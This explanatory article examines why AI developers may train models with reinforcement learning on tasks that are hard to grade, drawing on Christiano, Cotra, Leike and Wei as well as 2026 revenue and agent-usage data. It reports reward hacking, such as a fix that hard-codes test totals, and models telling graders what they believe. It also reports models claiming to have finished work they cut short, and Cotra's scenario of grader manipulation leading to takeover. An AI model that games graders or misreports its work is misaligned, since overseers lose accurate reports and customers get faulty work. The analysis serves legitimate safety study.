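# Economic incentives to train AI models on the tasks hardest to evaluate

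## What is the argument, and what does it rest on?

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and fluent language. Then it learns to imitate people doing useful things, such as answering a question or repairing a program. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Imitation alone produces a model that does roughly what the people in its examples would have done. RL can take it further, provided someone or something can score its attempts.

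A task is checkable if a developer can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably, for example by running a program against a good set of tests. Hard-to-evaluate tasks are those where scoring is slow, costly, disputed or easy to fool. Much of the work that customers might most like to hand over seems to be hard to evaluate, including projects that run for weeks without supervision, expert advice and open-ended research. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that developers will train models on such work anyway, using scores that are partly wrong, because too much money depends on it.

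### How a score shapes a model

Suppose a developer wants a model that repairs software. The model receives the code of an online shop that charges tax twice on some orders, and it makes eight attempts to fix it. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A test suite places a few sample orders and compares the totals with the right ones. Three attempts pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The developer repeats this many thousands of times with different faults.

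Two of the three passing attempts removed the duplicate tax. The third worked out which orders the test suite uses and wrote in their correct totals by hand, so every other customer still pays the tax twice. All three scored 1, so the update strengthens that trick as much as the real repair. The developer's intention is not part of the calculation and can affect the model only through the grader, which is whatever produces the score (here a test suite, elsewhere a person or another model), and through the score itself, called the reward signal. Researchers call the third attempt reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve, and they have collected many examples of it.

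Longer tasks follow the same pattern with more steps. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) describes an attempt as an episode made of timesteps. At each timestep the model observes something, acts, and observes the result, and at some timesteps it also receives a reward. Training pushes the model to maximise the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

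An evaluator's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the real quality of the work and e is the evaluator's error. Some error is random, as when a tired evaluator marks one good report down and one bad report up. Such mistakes average out over many attempts, so training still moves the model towards higher q, only more slowly. Other error is systematic, meaning that it favours certain behaviour. For example, a report that admits a gap in its data might deserve 6 and get 6, while a report that hides the gap deserves 4 but gets 7 because the evaluator never notices. Training then favours hiding the gap, and more training does not help, because training is designed to reinforce whatever scores higher.

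### Four premises and a conclusion

The worry about hard-to-evaluate work combines claims that different authors made at different times. Put together, they run as follows.

1. The work that customers would pay most to hand over is hard to evaluate.
2. A developer gains by training its models directly on that work.
3. The reward signal for that work is weak and partly wrong: it contains large evaluator error, or it arrives too rarely or too late to teach much.
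4. A developer that holds back and trains only on checkable tasks loses a great deal by it.

Therefore developers will train on hard-to-evaluate tasks with reward signals they know to be flawed.

These assumptions are in some tension, because the argument needs a reward signal that is accurate enough for training to improve the model's performance in the market, but wrong enough that part of the improvement is only apparent. If the scores for strategic advice, for example, were pure noise, training on them would teach a model nothing and no company would pay for it, while if they were accurate, there would be no cause for worry. How wide the range between these cases is, and how much valuable work falls within it, are empirical questions that reasoning about incentives can't answer.

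### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument is about measurement. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), described how people could lose control of AI without a sudden machine revolt. In the first half of his account, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Measurable proxies replace the real aims, and powerful systems pursue the proxies well past the point where doing so serves those aims.

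Christiano made the claim more precise in the discussion under the post. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the wording hid how violent the end of such a story would be. Christiano replied that if specifying goals is the only problem, developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people. Even a crude rule might be enough, such as choosing actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. He was worried about subtler failures, where the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for human reviewers.

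Shulman doubted that such a half-way state could last. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI, and would undo things like maximising clicks on Facebook. Despite his title, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

To conclude that developers will train AI on bad measures, the argument needs a reason why companies wouldn't simply leave alone the tasks that are hard to evaluate. His claim about measurement doesn't provide one. It is equally consistent with AI being superb at checkable tasks and mediocre at everything else because nobody bothers to train it on the rest. Verifier's law, a rule of thumb that AI masters tasks more readily the more easily people can check them, suggests this outcome.

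In her 2022 essay, Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described an invented company, Magma, that trains an invented model, Alex, to do the desk work of a scientist. Magma's method, which she called human feedback on diverse tasks, is reinforcement learning (RL) on a wide range of difficult work, scored by human judgement and automatic measures. She chose it because it used no new techniques. Developers in 2022 already combined next-word prediction, imitation and RL, and Magma differed in the scale of its training and the range and difficulty of its tasks.

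In her examples, the basis for reward changes as tasks become harder to evaluate. For software, Alex might earn reward for code that runs efficiently, has no bugs that a compiler or reviewer would catch, and is written in a style evaluators consider good. For business advice, the reward might combine how promising the ideas sound to evaluators with how well they work when people try them. Only the evaluators' judgment is available quickly, and it rewards advice that sounds right.

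Magma trains its model on such tasks because of what Cotra calls the "racing forward" assumption, that AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful models they can. Such a company wants a model that finds unexpected ways to reach difficult, open-ended goals, since that skill would help most in automating research. It designs tasks to develop this skill, and isn't satisfied with a model that only imitates people or excels in a narrow field.

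Training on these scores then passes the evaluators' mistakes on to the model. When evaluators hold a false belief and Alex knows better, Alex scores higher by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s and asked about the solar system. When evaluators notice some effects of Alex's work and miss others, training favors the effects they notice. For example, Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day but more vulnerable to a rare, very costly shortage.

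Cotra did not think such distortions were catastrophic in themselves. She observed that students, consultants and advertisers slant what they tell their audiences all the time, and society copes. She feared that a model that had learned to manipulate its graders would keep doing so in a setting where it had far more power, and would eventually seize control. People disagree about that further step, but the conclusion about what developers will train on can be true even if she is wrong about takeover.

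Readers can mistake Cotra's assumptions for findings. She wrote that she adopted "racing forward" and the assumption that companies make only basic safety efforts as starting points for her reasoning, "not because I believe they are true". She wanted to see what would happen if nobody took special care. She did lean towards "racing forward" in places, since she was not optimistic that companies would pause at a dangerous point and thought the assumption might turn out to be accurate. That was an informed guess in 2022, not evidence of how companies behave.

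A third strand came from Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described how AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Once models attempt tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably, he expected RL from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) to begin to fail. Chess remains easy to evaluate however strong the player becomes, because anyone can see who won. Economic policy is harder to evaluate, and Leike doubted that people have a good system for telling which policies are good.

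A year later, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the problem as supervising agents on hard tasks, rather than as controlling an AI that is smarter than its makers, as many people do. His typical case is a yes-or-no judgement for which no one has the true answer available, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He said developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but eventually will not be able to. His main example was alignment research, since experts find it hard to agree on what good alignment research is. His description matters for the economic argument because the problem no longer depends on superhuman intelligence. A company faces it as soon as it sells work that its own staff cannot easily judge.

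Leike is also the most hopeful of the three, and his hope bears on the claim that the reward signal is weak. He holds that evaluation is easier than generation. His examples are that most people can pick the smartphone they prefer but almost none can build one, and that someone told where a bug might be can confirm it much faster than find it. He concedes exceptions, such as handwriting, where signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If the principle holds for valuable work in general, a developer could use AI assistants to point out flaws to human graders, and the reward signal would improve as the models did.

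*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, gives the most recent and a less theoretical version of the worry. It describes a researcher's months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down what they had skipped. The author mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in RL, and has the impression that models' ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well. This is one person's experience, from unusually difficult and unsupervised use, and the author infers the cause from the behaviour without having seen the training. It still fits the argument well, because the models are commercial products that customers were paying for.

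### Which claims are about the world and which are about companies

Two of the four premises are empirical. Researchers can test whether the best-paid work is the hardest to evaluate by estimating pay and difficulty of evaluation separately and then comparing them, and the answer could be no. Some lucrative activities are easy to score. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* offers three ways to train an economically productive AI: maximise a virtual trading account, maximise a real one, or maximise the valuation of a company by any legal means. Each is riskier than the one before, but all three produce a score that doesn't depend on an evaluator's judgment.

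The claim that the reward signal is weak can also be tested, by comparing graders' scores with the verdicts of better-informed judges. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a serious opposing view, which is that usable signals will be plentiful once AI agents act in the real world, where costs, error rates, sales, exam results and energy use can all be measured. Cotra's story already includes such signals, but after Magma puts Alex to work, the rewards increasingly rest on crude observations such as whether profits are rising, because people can no longer judge the individual decisions behind them. Even an accurate profit figure may not show which of those decisions produced it.

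The claim that developers gain by training on hard-to-evaluate tasks is partly empirical and partly a forecast. Experiments can test whether training on imperfect scores makes a model better at advice or long projects, and whether practice on checkable tasks would have brought the same improvement without the bad scores. Improvement on one kind of task from training on another is called transfer. If transfer is strong, a company could train on mathematics and code, sell advice, and have little reason to train on flawed scores. The forecast is about whether companies will believe in transfer and whether they will wait to find out how strong it is.

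Of the argument's claims, the one about holding back relies most on forecasting. The loss in capability, revenue or time from holding back is measurable in principle, and later work may put rough figures on it. Cotra's *Appendices* on the Cold Takes blog add that safer kinds of oversight may prove less efficient, which would tempt companies to cut corners. But companies accept losses for the sake of reputation, law or conscience, and they may also act together. Cotra thought that a company without a long lead would see little point in holding back, since a rival would probably release a similar system, but she allowed that wide coordination was possible with much preparation. Deciding between these two expectations requires observing what developers buy, what they train on, and what they leave alone when a grader is poor.

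## What makes a task hard to evaluate?

A grader can be poor because the developer has spent too little on it, or because the task is hard to grade at any level of spending. Machine-learning papers often sort tasks into only two groups. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) counts a task as verifiable if results can be checked against a definitive right answer, as in mathematics or runnable code, and as non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds a middle group of problems that have an objective answer but take reasoning to check, for instance because two correct answers may look quite different.

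Much office work is still hard to evaluate. Suppose a company asks a model to pull one number out of each of a million PDF files, where the right table has a different name in every file and is sometimes only a blurry image. Each number is objectively right or wrong, but as Yang (2026) points out in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, the only way to check one is to open the file, find the table and read the number, which repeats the work the model was asked to do.

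A useful measure of how hard a task is to evaluate is the money and time needed to score it, along with how much error evaluators make. Difficulty measured this way is a matter of degree, and it can change when the developer prepares better or hires someone who knows more.

### The conditions for an easy grade

The best-known list of conditions comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

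From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a grader can check a solution in a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: graders can check many solutions at the same time.
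4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, rather than only sort them into right and wrong.

When all five conditions hold, a model can train for many steps and learn a lot from each. The fifth matters least, since most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) score answers as right or wrong, and averaging over many examples gives a finer measure. Some engineering tasks meet the fifth condition naturally. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, mentions programs that can run faster and materials that can conduct better. The fourth condition may also be less strict than it sounds, because *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims that the later stages of training are robust to incorrect rewards.

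Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because researchers would have had trouble noticing progress on tasks they couldn't score well. Wei also gives no scale for "ease of training" or "verifiability", so "proportional" is best read loosely.

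In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy asked whether an AI can practise a task, and named three conditions. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's conditions mostly describe the grader, while Karpathy's also cover the environment. For example, a price negotiation with a real supplier ends in an exact number, which makes a good score, but the negotiation can't be reset because the supplier remembers the first attempt.

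If a model can't practise a task, Karpathy expects its skill to come from generalisation, which can only be hoped for, or from weaker means such as imitation. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy thinks everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated. In the same notes, Karpathy stresses that a model's strengths depend on what the laboratories happen to put into its training. Easy grading makes a task attractive to train on, but doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will choose it.

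### Six kinds of difficulty

When a task fails these conditions, the way it fails determines what a developer can do about it.

The simplest obstacle is the work that checking takes. Yang's other example is translation, where really checking a paragraph means translating it again. Developers often ask a second model to check the first, but Yang objects that this is circular, because if checking is almost as hard as doing the task, it is unclear how much the second model's approval adds. Money helps, and so does preparation. Wei notes that a competition problem becomes trivial to check once the grader has the answer key, and that good test cases spare a grader from reading code line by line. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests once, and can then use them to score any number of attempts.

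The delay before a task's results are known is a separate problem, because paying more seldom shortens it. For example, even a hundred doctors can't find out this week what a diet does over ten years.

*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has reached a clear goal. Vague standards are therefore easy to confuse with disagreement among experts. "Make our website more welcoming" has an unclear goal, which a conversation with the client may clarify. Two economists who both want lower unemployment may still disagree about which policy would achieve it, and clarifying the goal won't settle their disagreement.

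Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical form to part of this difference. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the request, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request X removes. Suppose that eight answers to a client's question are equally likely to be the right one, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The client's letter narrows them to four and so removes 1 bit, which makes R* one third. A contract that the client forgot to attach would narrow them to two, and the choice between those two depends only on the client's taste. Majumdar splits the missing part accordingly:

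1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

In this example, the resolvable part δ_r and the subjective part δ_u are each one third. Supplying the contract removes δ_r, but more information never removes δ_u. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both parts are zero, as with formal proofs. A task is ideally verifiable if only δ_r is above zero, as with medical diagnosis, where more tests can help, and unverifiable if δ_u is above zero, as with creative writing and open-ended advice.

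Majumdar's theorem limits how well a model can match the right output. It doesn't cover grading, but the two are connected. A grader who hasn't seen the contract can't mark the answer properly either, and if the right answer depends on the reader's taste, two careful graders will give different marks. Majumdar also compared published benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the top models had similar scores, the best scores were near perfect, while scores on most writing benchmarks had stalled well below the maximum. This fits his theory, although writing scores could also have stalled because the graders are crude or because developers put less effort into writing.

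Some tasks are hard to evaluate because flaws in the work are hard to see. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* contrasts clumsy prose, which a reader can spot and fix, with code that contains a hidden security hole and engineering calculations that seem fine until the building collapses in the first storm. When flaws are hidden, the grader may be quick, cheap and confident, and experts may all agree, but the score is still wrong. Repeating the same kind of grading doesn't correct the error because it is systematic.

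Some tasks can't be repeated, such as a price negotiation, a merger or a company's response to a crisis. Evaluators can simulate the real event, but the score is then only as good as the simulation.

### A bug fix, a legal memo and a research direction

Three examples show how these difficulties combine: a repair to a program with a good test suite, a legal memo telling a client whether it can end a contract early, and a proposal for what a research team should work on for the next two years. The times and staff numbers below are invented round figures, meant only to show orders of magnitude.

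| | Bug fix with tests | Legal memo | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | High | High on the citations, lower on the advice | Low, sometimes even years later |
| Time to score one attempt | 1 minute of computing | 2 hours of a senior lawyer's time | 3 hours of expert reading for an opinion, 2 years for a result |
| Scoring many at once | Limited by machines | Limited by lawyers | Limited by experts, or by teams to try the ideas |
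| What can mislead the score | Code that fits only the tests | Confident advice that overlooks a precedent | A proposal that only sounds promising |
| Ranking attempts | Pass or fail, or share of tests passed | Marks out of ten | Rough ranking |
| Starting again | Restore the old code | Easy until the client acts on it | Easy for the proposal, impossible for the two years |
| Scored attempts a year | About 525 million | About 90,000 | About 60,000 opinions, or 10 results |

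If each test run takes a minute, a thousand machines running all year can score about 525 million bug fixes. If a lawyer works 1,800 hours a year and takes two hours to score each memo, a hundred lawyers can score 90,000 memos in a year. That is nearly 6,000 bug fixes for every memo, and the lawyers probably cost far more than the machines.

Disagreement among lawyers further reduces the number of memos they can usefully score. Suppose that lawyers' marks for the same memo typically vary by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that one memo really is half a point better than another. About 72 lawyers would have to read each memo before the gap between the two averages was twice as large as its random error. The hundred lawyers could then score only 1,250 memos a year. Training tolerates random error, so in practice a developer would use far fewer readers per memo. However, extra readers would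 not remove a preference that most lawyers share, such as one for firm conclusions.

The figures for research directions matter most for the argument about incentives. If a developer waits for results, and twenty teams each spend two years on a proposal, it gets ten results a year, which is almost nothing to train on. If it instead asks three experts to spend an hour each on every proposal, a hundred experts can score 60,000 a year, nearly as many as the legal memos. But those scores measure whether experts liked the proposal, not whether the research worked. A shortage of scores therefore rarely stops a developer from training on hard-to-evaluate work. It can usually buy plenty of them if it accepts that they measure only something close to what it wants.

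### Credence goods

Economists studied this problem in ordinary markets long before AI developers faced it, sorting goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a good that buyers can judge by inspecting it before they buy, and wine as one they can judge only after buying or drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. Expert advice is the standard example. A client whose lawyer advised against a lawsuit will probably never know whether it would have succeeded.

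*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, describes three things that can go wrong when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than necessary (overtreatment), or do something cheap and bill for something expensive (overcharging). The paper cites a survey for the US Department of Transportation, which estimated that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if informed buyers turn down operations they don't need.

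In their model, the kind of cheating depends on what the buyer can observe. A driver who pays only if the car runs, and never sees the repair, risks being overcharged. A driver who asks for the old parts can confirm that the mechanic replaced them but can't tell whether they needed replacing, so the risk becomes overtreatment. The flaws in an AI model's work similarly depend on what the grader checks. If a grader scores a legal memo by the number of relevant cases it cites, training will favour memos with too many cases. If the grader looks only at the final recommendation, careless reasoning that happens to reach the right answer scores as well as careful reasoning. Unlike the mechanic, the AI model can develop these flaws without intending to cheat.

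The comparison has limits, because a developer may be able to check a service that is a credence good for its buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may have no problem judging a doctor's proposal, and a developer can hire doctors to grade medical answers. The cases that matter for training are those in which even the best available experts can't judge the work well. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* found it funny that so many smart people disagree on whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

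### Work that becomes checkable with time

A business strategy that nobody can evaluate today may be fairly easy to evaluate in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. Forecasts are the clearest case, since the event either happens or doesn't. With a six-month delay, the model can learn from its last mistakes and try again only twice a year. The delay doesn't limit how many attempts a developer can score, because 90,000 memos can wait for their outcomes at the same time.

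Outcomes also measure the quality of advice less precisely than they seem to. A strategy can fail through bad luck even if it was good, or succeed only because the market was growing. If a client ignores the advice, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

A developer can avoid the wait by using old questions. It could ask a model to advise on a dispute that a court has since decided, and grade the advice against the judgment. But the model may have read about the judgment in training, in which case a good score shows only that it remembers. The developer would need disputes decided after the model's training text ends, and there are fewer of those.

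Some tasks also become checkable because models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving twelve models from a three-year period the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Judgments about which work is hard to evaluate may therefore be out of date, especially if people formed them with weaker models. Other work may remain hard to evaluate no matter how much time passes. Experts can still disagree years later about whether a research programme was a good idea, because nobody knows what its researchers would have found if they had worked on something else.

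### Why software is only partly checkable

Software is a common example of a checkable task, but opinions differ on which software is easy to check. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. The engineer Marc Brooker argues nearly the opposite in *What’s Easy Now?*. He expects system software to become easy for AI because automatic tests give it rich feedback, while user interfaces and architecture (how the parts of a program fit together) will stay hard because they need human judgment. Both can be right, because a visitor can tell within minutes whether the login button works, but not whether the engineers organised the code sensibly.

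Even the part that tests do cover needs care. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on models that operate graphical interfaces, sets a minimum standard for each training task. If E₀ is the state in which an attempt begins, E* is a correctly finished state and R is the grader, then

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The tests for the online shop that charged tax twice pass this standard, because the broken shop scores 0 and a real repair scores 1. But a version with the expected totals written in by hand also scores 1. The standard covers only two of a huge number of possible states, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage that tests and repairs graders to make sure they capture the instruction.

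Graders can also reject correct work. A task that no model solves may be hard or have a broken grader, and *K2-Horizon* found both cases among tasks that models had failed in all four attempts. The most common cause of false failures was that the reference solution and the grader derived the answer in the same way and shared a mistake, so the grader approved the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. In one genuine failure, on a materials-science task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion instead of multiplying. The team now accepts that a task is hard only after an independent check has put the expected answer back into the original problem.

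Good tests and a correct reference solution still don't measure how well a solution is designed. Suppose two programmers each make an honest attempt to stop a shop's software from charging tax twice. One corrects the function that calculates tax. The other leaves the faulty function alone and subtracts the extra tax at checkout. Both repairs produce correct orders and pass every test. With the second repair, the fault returns a year later when a new kind of discount uses the old function. A careful reviewer would reject the checkout patch today, but a test suite that covers only today's orders gives both repairs the same score.

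## How much demand is there for autonomous agents, expert advice and long projects?

A developer has a reason to train on work that its graders can't judge well only if someone will pay for that work. There are three main kinds of demand. Businesses buy agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies and private users ask models for advice they might otherwise get from a lawyer, a doctor or a financial analyst. Developers themselves want models that can do research, because faster research gives them better models sooner.

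### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, US rules required it to file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, with audited accounts for past full years, though figures for part of a year can be unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and the public learns about its sales from its executives and from people who speak to reporters anonymously.

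Anthropic's annual and half-year figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). For OpenAI's third quarter, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), each relied on an unnamed person. The latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

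| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing, full year, so audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing, full year, so audited |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing, possibly unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Amended company filing, possibly unaudited |
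| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Anonymous source |
| OpenAI, yearly pace at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

OpenAI's two figures are compatible. Annualised revenue projects the current pace of sales over twelve months. A quarter of $10 billion is an average pace of $40 billion a year, and sales were rising during the quarter. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, published on a small news site, that an earlier figure of about $70 billion came down to $50 billion partly because of different accounting. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the table doesn't prove that Anthropic sells 70% more.

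Growth has become less steady. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat in the two months to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

### How much of the money pays for agents

Those totals include everything from chatbot subscriptions to automated programming. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credits coding agents with the company's recovery from two poor quarters. In Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, he says people discussing coding hardly mentioned OpenAI during those quarters, but in the third its coding tools caught on and business customers overtook consumers as its largest source of revenue. This is the company's own account, and "business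 customers" also covers ordinary office subscriptions.

Anthropic's best-known agent is Claude Code, a programming tool. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) says that Claude Code made the company an early leader in automated programming, and that technology giants such as Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's products. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic was then selling at a pace of about $46 billion a year, so the tool would account for only about 5% of sales. Coding's real share is almost certainly higher, and could be many times larger, because the Claude Code figure may have been months old and would leave out programmers who use Claude through another company's tool.

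Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so they pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Its revenue therefore measures how much work customers give Claude, and only indirectly how well Claude does it. That revenue is also concentrated. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the year to September, but the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Decisions by a few companies can therefore have a large effect on revenue. The Hindustan Times article describes large technology customers steering staff towards tools built in-house, and companies of all kinds limiting what their engineers spend on AI.

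*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling means moving beyond experiments and pilots. The shares within any single function are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) puts them at 12% of all respondents for information technology, 11% for knowledge management and 10% for software engineering.

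Only 37% of respondents said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. Yet 80% said it made them personally more productive. Companies may need time to reorganise before this raises earnings, or the gains may be smaller than employees think. Many organisations are therefore paying for AI before they can see a return. Some are also shifting spending from other software, with 32% of respondents saying their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it themselves. About 20% said that the cost of AI limited how much they used it.

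### How long the tasks are

Customers are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of OpenAI's agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. It also found a nearly tenfold increase over the same period in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, according to an automated estimate.

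The tenfold rise in requests is direct evidence of demand for long projects, but it doesn't measure finished work and may have started from a very small share. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every measurement comes from OpenAI.

Longer requests make sense only if models can finish more of them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

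The longest task that a model had an even chance of finishing grew from a quick question to half a day's work, and then to two days' work. Each increase adds jobs that a developer can offer to sell whole, without the customer having to split them up and supervise each piece.

Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the period and the method. METR's January 2026 figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024, but in March METR corrected its calculations, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling every 4.2 months, using METR's stricter horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. If the 50% horizon also doubled every 4.2 months, it would take a little over a year to grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of a person's work.

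METR warns that with its present tasks, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A test can't distinguish between models that can do nearly everything in it. METR's tasks are also mostly software work that a program can score, so the trend mostly reflects easily checked work and may not hold for a two-day legal analysis. A company that delegates a two-day job also usually wants a much better than even chance that it will be finished.

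### Advice

Spending on advice is harder to find in the accounts, because people get advice through the same subscriptions they use for everything else. OpenAI has told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These figures imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, but they don't separate people who ask about a rash or a rental contract from people who want a birthday poem.

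Developers are beginning to sell directly to the professions. PYMNTS describes a version of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, aimed first at investment banking and equity research. It helps firms produce financial models, research notes and client presentations. The launch shows where OpenAI expects demand, but not how much clients have bought.

Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Anthropic's Claude Enterprise product for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Many lawyers charge more than that for a quarter of an hour. Most office workers may ask Claude for little that they would otherwise pay an expert to do. Or they may already get valuable advice very cheaply, and developers could charge far more for a model that people trusted with a whole case. The average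 price is consistent with both possibilities, but the second would give developers a much stronger incentive to train on advice.

The McKinsey survey offers some support for the second. Half of the respondents said AI helped them make better decisions. Among those whose organisations regularly use AI in strategy and corporate finance, 31% said it had lowered costs there in the past year, close to the 33% for software engineering. But these are respondents' impressions, and managers can be satisfied with advice that is wrong.

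Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, though, and none of these figures separates out spending by law firms, hospitals or consultancies.

### Research, where the developers are their own customers

AI developers are the main buyers of AI for open-ended research. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value of internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

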